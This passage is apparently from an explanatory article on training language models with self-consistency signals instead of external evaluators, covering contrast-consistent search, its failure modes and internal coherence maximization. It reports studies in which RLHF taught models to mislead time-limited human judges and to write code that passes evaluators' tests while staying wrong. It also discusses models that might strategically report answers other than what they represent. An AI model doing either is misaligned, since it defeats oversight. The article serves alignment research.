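# Training language models on their own consistency, without an external evaluator

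## What does it mean to train a model on its own consistency?

Training a language model on its own consistency means using agreement among the model's judgments as the training signal. Normally, people provide the signal by writing correct answers or rating the model's outputs, or another program scores the outputs. Consistency methods use no such external evaluator. Researchers have developed them since about 2022, mainly to train models on tasks where people can no longer judge the model's work reliably. The goal is often called unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or concepts it already has, without labels for the task.

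### How a model usually learns a task

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a model judge whether solutions to problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, are correct. They present each solution as a claim that the model completes with "True" or "False". In one GSM8K problem, Arnel has ten equally full boxes of pencils, keeps ten pencils and gives the rest to five friends, who get eight each. The problem is to find how many pencils were in each box. A correct solution adds the 40 shared pencils to the ten Arnel kept and divides the total by ten to get five. An incorrect solution leaves out the ten he kept and gets four.

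Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. After the pencil claim, such a model puts some probability on "True" and some on "False", but its guess can be poor. Wen and colleagues found that pretrained models given no labelled examples in the prompt were often no better than chance at this kind of judgment.

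The simplest remedy is to fine-tune the model on labels. Someone marks a few thousand solutions true or false, and the developers continue next-token training on these examples until "True" becomes the likely completion after correct solutions. Researchers call the marks golden labels when they come from the benchmark's reference answers.

Many outputs can't be checked against a single right answer, so developers train a reward model to score them. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and a second model, usually a copy of the first, learns to assign scores that predict those choices. In reinforcement learning, the first model then writes several solutions to the pencil problem, the reward model scores each one, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring solutions more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In arithmetic,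 a short program can replace the reward model by comparing the final number with a stored answer. Developers call the resulting scores verifiable rewards.

### Why the evaluator has to be capable

These signals reflect the limits of whoever produced them. If a hurried annotator marks the four-pencil solution "True", fine-tuning on that label makes the model more likely to answer "True" for other solutions with the same mistake. A reward model learns to predict the annotator's approval, so it also repeats the mistake on new solutions, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and that a model trained to optimize human ratings may produce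 errors the raters cannot detect. They doubt that larger models alone will solve this, because the problem is in the training objective, not in the model's abilities.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effects of training on ratings. They distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the automatic proxy for that person's verdict that training optimizes. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning. The judges had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. In one question-answering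 set-up, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In programming, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

In a pilot study for the programming experiment, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model during training when its program passed the two simplest tests. After training, the model wrote programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were still partly wrong, and that were harder to read.

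Experts without a time limit would have caught more errors, and these models had only 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that training depends on the evaluator's ability to catch errors. The evaluator doesn't have to be able to solve the task itself, since checking is sometimes easier than solving, but in practice it usually has to be at least as able as the model on that task to catch the model's errors. Once it can no longer catch them, further training on its verdicts increases its approval of the model's answers but does little to improve them.

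### Bringing out what the model already represents

One way to work around a weak evaluator is to collect human labels only on easy problems and hope that the behaviour carries over to hard ones. This approach is called easy-to-hard generalization. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies it alongside methods that use no labels.

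The label-free methods rest on the claim that a pretrained model may already represent correctness somewhere in its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text), even when its outputs do not reflect it. Text about arithmetic, for example, contains both right and wrong solutions, and telling them apart can help a model predict how the text continues. If the claim is right, training would only need to make the model's outputs reflect a concept it has already learned.

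There is decent evidence for this premise. Wen and colleagues (2025) cite findings that pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solve at least as many problems as their further-trained versions, and that activations carry strong signals of whether reasoning is correct. Lambert describes a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 after its developers reworked the later training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But Lambert expects this "elicitation" view to hold only for light further training, and not for frontier models, which developers now train with a great deal of reinforcement learning. The premise is more likely to hold for a concept that is common in pretraining text, such as arithmetical correctness, than for a skill the model has yet to acquire.

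Consistency training without labels still relies on supervision, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes to the pretrained model. On this account, the consistency step is unsupervised, but the full pipeline, including pretraining, is semi-supervised.

Finding the representation still requires a property that correct answers have and that anyone can check without knowing the answers, and consistency is one such property. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define inconsistency generally. Suppose that whenever the inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy some relation P, the true answers must satisfy some relation Q. A model f is inconsistent if P holds for the inputs but Q fails for f(x₁), f(x₂), …. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of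 getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

Such checks work even on a model that plays better than any person who might examine it. Rotating or mirroring a chess position with no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win. Yet for 0.6% of such positions, the evaluations by Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, shifted by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

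Fluri and colleagues use consistency as a test, which can only prove that a model has made an error. Training on consistency treats agreement as a sign of correctness, which is a much weaker inference. For example, someone who answers every yes-or-no question wrongly will never contradict themselves about a statement and its negation. The inference depends on the assumption that being correct is the easiest way for this particular model to be consistent on this particular data. Most of the disagreement about these methods is about when that assumption holds.

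### Four kinds of consistency

**Between a statement and its negation.** The question "Did each box hold five pencils?" can be completed with "Yes" or "No". Exactly one completion is true, so their probabilities of being true should add up to 1. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from Burns and colleagues, trains a probe to give probabilities that meet this condition and are close to 0 or 1. The probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and training it leaves the model unchanged.

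Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from the 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues, seeks consistency **among labels across many examples**. It searches for true-or-false labels that the pretrained model can predict from one another and that obey simple logical rules. For example, "four" and "five" cannot both be right for the pencil problem. Developers then fine-tune the model on these labels as if people had supplied them. Bootstrapping is a similar method that needs less computation, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples in the next round's prompt.

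**Among repeated answers to one question.** If the model solves the pencil problem 30 times and 18 of its solutions give the answer five, a majority-vote reward gives 1 to each of those 18 and 0 to the rest. The idea comes from a well-known way to get better answers without training, which is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this answer as reliably more accurate than a single attempt. The method needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits problems with a final number but not essays.

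One type of reward is based on **the model's confidence in its own output**. It is higher when the model gave high probability to the tokens it wrote, or when its predictions at each step concentrated on few alternatives. This is consistency only in a loose sense, since the method may look at only one solution. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list five formulas of this type and treat them as closely related to majority voting, because a model that puts most of its probability on one answer will also keep repeating it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, caution that none of these quantities is a probability of being correct unless someone has calibrated it against outside evidence.

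CCS and ICM classify existing statements, whereas the majority-vote and confidence rewards score solutions that the model writes during reinforcement learning. ICM's labels can also be used in reinforcement learning, by training a reward model on them.

### Self-critique and checking programs

Self-critique resembles these methods because the model is again the judge. But in self-critique, the model grades an output against written criteria, such as a rubric or a list of principles, and the grade becomes the training signal. The standard comes from the people who wrote the criteria and from how the model interprets them, and the grades don't have to agree with one another.

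The difference matters in practice even when correctness is the only criterion. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer GSM8K problems, judge its own answers and train on those judgments. The share of answers that passed the model's own judging rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. When reasoning was allowed, on a related set of problems where accuracy began at 84%, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 points.

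When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was shown, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. Grading then becomes a comparison of two separately produced answers, similar to the agreement that majority voting relies on. However, the judge's own answers to these problems were right about 93% of the time, which favoured this method. If the judge had made the same mistake as the answer it was grading, it would have accepted that answer.

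Some rewards come from programs that check the model's output. For example, a test suite runs the model's code, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof. These programs count as external evaluators, even if no person looks at the output, because their evidence comes from outside the model.

### Three ways to fail

A model can score very well on consistency and still be wrong, for reasons that call for different remedies.

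The consistency signal may track a concept other than correctness. Suppose the prompt mentions a character who agrees with one of two solutions. Labels that follow the character's opinion can score as well for consistency as labels that follow correctness. An unsupervised method tends to find whichever feature is more prominent in the model's representation of the data. When Canavan and colleagues added such a character to GSM8K problems, most of the methods they tested lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

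The signal can also track the right concept while the model's belief, meaning the answer its internal state encodes, is false. A model that regularly overlooks the ten pencils Arnel kept will answer "four" in most of its samples. Training on a majority-vote reward then rewards "four" and entrenches the mistake. A cleverer search would not help, because the answer the model represents is itself wrong. He et al. conclude that rewards from agreement or confidence work when the model's initial confidence lines up with correctness, and fail badly when it does not.

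The remaining possibility is that the model represents the right answer but strategically gives a different one because that serves some end. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a related gap between what a model represents and what its overseers can see. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts what cameras and sensors will show, and some plans tamper with a camera so that the picture looks fine whatever is really happening. The model's internal state includes the tampering, but the people watching the screen can't see it.

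Ordinary training does not determine whether a model will report the truth or what the questioner thinks is the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that both strategies earn the same score on every question whose answer the questioner already knows. Consistency does not obviously distinguish them either, since a model can report the questioner's opinions without contradicting itself.

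This case is hard to separate from the wrong-concept case, because "what the questioner believes" is also a concept, and a probe could pick it up in a model with no strategy. A strategic model is harder to deal with because its behaviour may adapt to the method itself. Canavan and colleagues did not test models that might deliberately interfere with elicitation. They also warn that failures of unsupervised elicitation can go unnoticed until they do serious damage. These methods are attractive because trustworthy answers are lacking, but those answers are also what researchers would normally use to notice that a method has failed.

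## Can negation alone reveal what a model believes?

Negation alone cannot reveal what a model believes, because features other than truth also take opposite values on a statement and its negation. Still, Burns and colleagues' negation-based method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), often finds a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Much of the later work is about why CCS succeeds when it does.

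CCS trains only a probe, not the language model, but the methods that train the model descend from it. They share its approach, which is to pick a property that correct answers must have, turn it into an objective, and optimize that objective without labels. Going from CCS to training a model is a short step, since a probe's outputs can serve as labels.

### How CCS trains a probe

CCS needs a set of yes-or-no questions and access to the model's activations. Each question becomes a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For the question about the five pencils, x⁺ ends in "Yes" and x⁻ ends in "No". Other tasks use other opposites, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review.

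The model processes both texts, and the researcher records its activations for each, usually at the last token of the last layer. The two lists of numbers, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), differ for two reasons: the texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. Only truth is of interest, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts:

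φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

The two groups now have the same average, which removes most of the effect of the final word. But if nearly all the "Yes" texts are true, their average also includes whatever the model uses to represent truth, and subtracting the average removes that too. Burns and colleagues used datasets in which each answer was right half the time, which requires labels to arrange. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that CCS is therefore not fully unsupervised, and shows that imbalanced training data can make it fail.

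The probe turns each adjusted list of activations into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses θ and b to make the sum of two penalties, or losses, as small as possible on average over all the pairs. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two texts of a pair, the losses are:

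consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Suppose the probe assigns 0.9 to the "Yes" text about the pencils and 0.2 to the "No" text. The two outputs should add up to 1, not 1.1, so the consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

Neither loss is enough without the other. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text has a consistency loss of (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0, although it has learned nothing. The confidence loss penalizes this probe by 0.5² = 0.25 on every pair. The confidence loss also has a trivial solution, since a probe can minimize it by outputting 0 for every text, but the consistency loss of that probe is 1.

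After training, CCS averages two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the pencils this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes". Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss, so the choice required no labels.

The average in the last step is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. The constant b then cancels, so the answer depends only on whether θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive. CCS therefore compares two answers to the same question, and it can succeed even if no single boundary separates all the true texts from all the false ones.

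Fry and colleagues also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. They applied CCS to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the probe's outputs looked much more confident on the encoder's activations than on the decoder's, but its accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder.

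### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topics, logical inference, story completion, common sense and questions about passages. They compared it with zero-shot prediction, which takes the answer to which the model assigns a higher probability. To make the comparison fair, they calibrated the zero-shot predictions by moving the threshold until each answer came up half the time. They left T0 out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

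CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, against 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prediction. It was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with a standard deviation across wordings of 3.2 points instead of 6.1. The gain varied by model, with accuracy rising from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but falling by about two points for RoBERTa. A supervised probe, trained with labels on the same kind of activations, reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not extract. The models are old and small by current standards, and these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

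Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would still work when the model's outputs were wrong. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. Most of the models gave about the same answers as before, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

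The model may retain the right answer internally while it outputs a wrong one, but the paper contains two reasons for caution. First, a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect, so the absurd answers may have disrupted the model because they were unusual rather than because it imitated them. Second, the CCS figure comes from the encoder. On the decoder's activations, which are closer to the output, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as the accuracy of the outputs did. The safest interpretation is that the prefix disturbed the later part of the network and CCS could read an earlier part. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a model that gives false answers for a purpose.

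Two further results make it unlikely that the probe just copies the model's outputs or learns the quirks of one dataset. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. CCS also classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy using DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, on inputs where its output at the final token should carry little information about the answer. A zero-shot method adapted to the same outputs reached 71.6%.

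### Which side means "true"?

CCS sorts the questions into two groups with opposite answers, but it does not determine which group is "Yes". A probe that gives 0.9 to true texts and 0.1 to false ones has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure.

Telling which group contains the true statements takes one bit of information from labels, which a few questions with known answers would normally supply. Burns and colleagues describe a way to do this without labels. Suppose the probe puts statements A and B in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so "A and B" is false and "A or B" is true. Whichever group the probe assigns "A and B" to is therefore the false one.

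Burns and colleagues present the proposal as possible in principle. It works only if the model can evaluate combined statements such as "A and B", and it assumes that the probe has found truth. If the probe has instead found what some person believes, the test will show which group that person considers false, because a sensible person also rejects "A and B" when they reject B.

### Why a low loss is not evidence of truth

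Burns and colleagues justified CCS by arguing that few features other than truth would satisfy its consistency requirement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy that requirement equally well.

Their Theorem 1 starts from any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The rule can be arbitrary, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Now define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. This probe has the lowest possible loss, and its prediction for each question is h. The proof consists of putting these outputs into the formulas:

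consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

prediction = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe has the same loss whether h is the correct answer, which is what CCS is meant to find, or the parity of the word count, which would make the probe useless.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so Theorem 2 covers the general case. Given any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, we can construct a probe that sorts them the new way with the same consistency loss. For each question that the new way sorts differently, we replace both of the original probe's outputs with 1 minus the output. For the pencil question, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the prediction drops from 0.85 to 0.15 and the answer changes from "Yes" to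 "No".

The theorem needs a small correction to the confidence loss. The original version rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so a probe that had to give every text the same number would do best with 0.4, not 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the pencil question, both versions equal 0.01.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the two theorems prove only that such probes exist. The theorems don't show that training will find them, or that a probe of the form CCS uses can express them. For new questions, a weighted sum of activations can compute the parity of the word count only if the model happens to represent it. The restriction is weaker on the training data, where there are often fewer texts than activations. In that case, a weighted sum can reproduce nearly any balanced labelling of the texts.

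The probe that training produces thus depends on the model, the prompt and the optimization procedure. The theorems remove one argument for CCS, that a low loss is itself evidence that the probe has found truth. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so in practice.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran those experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and on two versions of T5, one of which was further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two standard methods that don't use logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means sorts data into clusters. They applied both methods to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻). For each test, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting weights.

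One experiment used film reviews labelled positive or negative, adding the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On the original prompts, all the methods recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. On the altered prompts, sentiment accuracy with Chinchilla fell to about 50%, the level of chance. PCA and k-means instead separated the prompts by the added word. A substantial number of the CCS probes did the same with 100% accuracy, while others did not.

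The words "Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to occur in a real dataset, so the next test used something more natural. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen view of the review. The unsupervised methods mostly learned to predict Alice's view and did poorly on the review itself. With the instruction-tuned version of T5, the prompt had to repeat Alice's view several times to produce a similarly clear effect.

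In the last of these tests, the prompt implied Alice's answer without stating it. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and half the texts were about companies. Worked examples in the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and always gives a wrong answer when the topic is a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for the company texts but did well on the others. PCA and k-means remained accurate on Chinchilla, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained T5.

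In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how the random word can mislead CCS in the banana experiment. Both texts of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both the same output and incur a high consistency loss. But suppose the model also represents a combined feature, which is on for "positive … Banana" and "negative … Shed" and off for the other two combinations. This feature is on for exactly one text in each pair, so a probe that reads it is consistent and confident on every pair, and it answers "positive" for banana and "negative" for shed. This is the probe from Theorem 1, with the random word as h. Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models do represent such combinations.

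The same mechanism limits what the Alice experiments can show. As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe may only register whether the word in Alice's stated view matches the word at the end of the text, rather than track her opinion. The experiments still prove that CCS can find something other than truth, but they are weak evidence that the model separately represents what Alice believes. The implied-opinion test provides better evidence because its prompt has no such word to match, but the effect was partial and clear in only one model.

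Farquhar and colleagues also found that prompt wording mattered without any planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they used a prompt that presented the answers as those of a careful professor and included an instruction to take questions literally. This raised accuracy with Chinchilla, especially for PCA and k-means. If the methods were recovering fixed knowledge from the model, that instruction should have made no difference.

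### How much does the consistency loss contribute?

CCS combines contrast pairs with a new loss, and its success may owe more to the pairs. Emmons (2023) argued this in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, using the original paper's results. Burns and colleagues had also classified the questions with PCA, using only the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. PCA reached 97% of CCS's accuracy, and a related clustering method reached 98%. The CCS paper's table now gives 70.1% and 70.2% for the two methods, against 71.2% for CCS, so the gap is smaller than Emmons reported.

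The agreement is less of a coincidence than it seems. Let X and Y be the positions of the two texts of a pair along some direction. Subtracting the group averages has made the mean of each zero, so the variance of the difference is:

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is large when the two texts lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore looks for roughly the same things as CCS, a point Emmons credits to Nora Belrose. On this view, the methods succeed mainly because the pairs are built so that truth is the largest remaining difference between two nearly identical texts.

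Fry and colleagues found similar results with a different set of objectives. Averaged over five datasets and four sets of activations, PCA reached 73.1% accuracy and CCS 71.1%. Their own objective reached 75.6%, but they used labels to tune it. Even probes with random, untrained weights averaged 63.9%, probably partly because the scoring rule assigns "Yes" and "No" in whichever way gives the higher accuracy.

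Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7b, they trained probes with only one of the two losses. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, but between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. Burns and colleagues had added the confidence loss to prevent the solution in which every output is 0.5, yet accuracy did not recover when Schouten and Bloem prevented that solution by other means.

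Their explanation is that consistency means little along a direction where the activations hardly vary. Every output along such a direction is close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1 whatever the texts are about. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, where consistency is informative. On this account, a direction's consistency should be judged relative to how much the activations vary along it.

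The same experiments also show a case where Emmons's conclusion fails. When Schouten and Bloem took the activations at the answer word, PCA nearly always did about as well as CCS. When they took them at the full stop that follows, PCA fell to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where the typical CCS probe stayed above 90%. PCA finds the direction of greatest variation, which at the full stop was apparently not truth. The consistency loss is therefore useful mainly when truth is not the most prominent difference within pairs.

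### Would labels avoid the problem?

A probe trained on labels can also learn the wrong feature. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) followed a method by Azaria and Mitchell to train supervised probes on LLaMA 30b, using simple true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On scientific facts, a topic not included in the training data, the probes classified between 81% and 83% of statements correctly, depending on the layer.

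Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. They also trained new probes on the original facts and 550 labelled negations of statements about companies, but these reached only 53% to 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative statements but doesn't reverse when "not" is added.

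The consistency loss is meant to prevent this mistake, because the loss is high when a probe gives a statement and its negation similar scores. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS also failed to generalize in basic ways. Farquhar and colleagues summarize this result as showing that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no list of consistency properties can guarantee success, because other things a model represents may share those properties with truth. Adding more properties rules out some of these alternatives, but may not rule out all of them.

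The answer depends mainly on how many features in a model behave like truth. Farquhar and colleagues discuss Burns's reply that if there are only a few, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires a model to anticipate what different political groups, cultures and famous people would say, and a feature for each group's beliefs would help with that. A coherent set of beliefs satisfies the consistency properties of truth even if the beliefs are false. Nobody has counted these features, so this part of the disagreement is unresolved.

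### Attempts to repair CCS

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalization, which removes distracting features before training starts. They first average the activations of the two texts in each pair. Whatever differs between the texts, including truth, should cancel in this average, leaving what they share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages. Within each cluster, they subtract the mean "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the mean "No" activation from the "No" texts. Among the banana pairs, the combined feature that misled CCS is on for every "positive" text, so subtracting the cluster's mean removes it but keeps truth, which varies within the cluster.

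They repeated the random-word and stated-opinion experiments on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | Method | Standard normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The improvement is large, though the problem may also be smaller than Farquhar and colleagues suggested. Laurito and colleagues found that Alice's stated opinion interfered with the probes less than in the original study. When they followed up the topic-classification experiment on three models, they could not reproduce the failure, and standard CCS remained highly accurate.

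Cluster normalization did not reduce CCS's sensitivity to the prompt. On a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the careful professor prompt. With cluster normalization, it scored 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method removes distracting features but cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. No planted word distinguishes the two prompts, so the clustering has nothing to remove.

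Another approach is to find all the directions that behave consistently and inspect them. Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS losses with a problem that linear algebra can solve exactly. For each direction, they measure how much more the differences within pairs vary than the texts themselves do. This amounts to keeping only the consistency term, −2E[XY], in the equation for Var(X − Y). The solution is a ranked list of directions that doesn't depend on random starting weights. This is an advantage over CCS, whose accuracy on one dataset of logical inferences ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting weights.

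The list also helps to diagnose failures. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, CCS was usually close to chance. Schouten and Bloem found two directions that stood out. The first separated texts about unpleasant events from texts about pleasant ones, such as "His guests went hungry" and "His guests were gracious" for a host who served dinner. The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe. CCS had failed because the two choices in a COPA question often differ in sentiment as well as in truth. However, people had to read the examples to recognize the first direction as sentiment, and they needed labels to show that the second tracked truth.

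Negation affects a model's activations apart from changing whether a statement is true, and Schouten and Bloem confirmed that truth and the presence of a negation occupy separate directions in Llama-2. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the predicate instead of negating the statement. It pairs a false statement such as "The Sun is a planet" with a true one that is also affirmative, so the difference between them does not mix truth with negation. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) largely keeps the original framework, including the CCS losses, but adds new measures of how robust the recovered knowledge is. It also treats the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth, an interpretation that Fry and colleagues had advised against.

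CCS uses pairs to find a direction that flips between the two texts, whereas Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use them to find directions to discard. They have a model judge the same input under different instructions, such as to answer "Yes" or "No", to answer "A" or "B", or to say whether the answer is incorrect instead of correct. They subtract the activations under one instruction from those under another and find the few directions, typically about eight, in which these differences concentrate. Because only the instruction changes, these directions reflect how the model must express its judgment. Removing them from a probe should leave the part that reads the judgment itself.

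The probes were trained on ordinary questions and tested on negated ones. Their scores are AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. When judging whether one statement follows from another, the unmodified probe scored 0.504 and the corrected probe 0.827. When judging whether a response is safe, they scored 0.480 and 0.891. In both cases the corrected probe did about as well as one trained directly on the negated question, even though that question was not used to find the directions to remove.

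Finding those directions took no benchmark labels, but training the main probe did. In effect, the labels determined which concept the probe read, and the unlabelled pairs made the reading robust to rewording. Jang and colleagues also tried replacing the labels with the model's own ordinary verdicts. The corrected probe recovered those verdicts even when the model's answers under negation contradicted them. However, a probe trained this way inherits any mistakes in the verdicts.

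## How does internal coherence maximization produce training labels?

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes labels step by step. It keeps every change that improves a score, and some that don't. ICM uses only the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word, whereas CCS needs access to the model's activations.

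### Scoring a set of labels

The input is a list of claims without labels. Wen and colleagues made their mathematical claims by having language models generate several solutions to each GSM8K problem. For judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, they used Alpaca, a dataset in which each user query comes with two responses. Each pair gives two claims, one that response A is better than response B and one that B is better than A. The words "I think this Claim is" follow every claim, and the model's next word is the label.

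To check how well one label fits the rest, ICM fills the prompt with all the other claims and their labels, adds the claim in question at the end, and records the probability that the model gives to its label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

predictability(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims in D)

Here D is the set of labelled claims, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. A label with probability 0.9 contributes log 0.9 = −0.11 and a label with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69. The best possible total is 0, which requires every label to have probability 1. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes ICM's objective as a bidirectional variant of the joint likelihood of all the labels. ICM predicts each label from all the others, not only from the ones before it as a joint likelihood does.

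Suppose the labels in the prompt mark correct solutions "True" and incorrect ones "False". A capable model can infer that pattern, and it will then give "True" a high probability after the solution that finds five pencils in each box. If the labels are random, there is no pattern, and the model will give most of them a probability close to 0.5. A high total therefore means that the labels follow some rule that the model can infer from examples. That rule may not be the intended one, and the easiest rule is to give every claim the same label. After a hundred claims marked "True", the model will probably predict "True" for the next claim regardless of its content.

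The second part of the score is there to block such solutions. It counts contradictions between labels:

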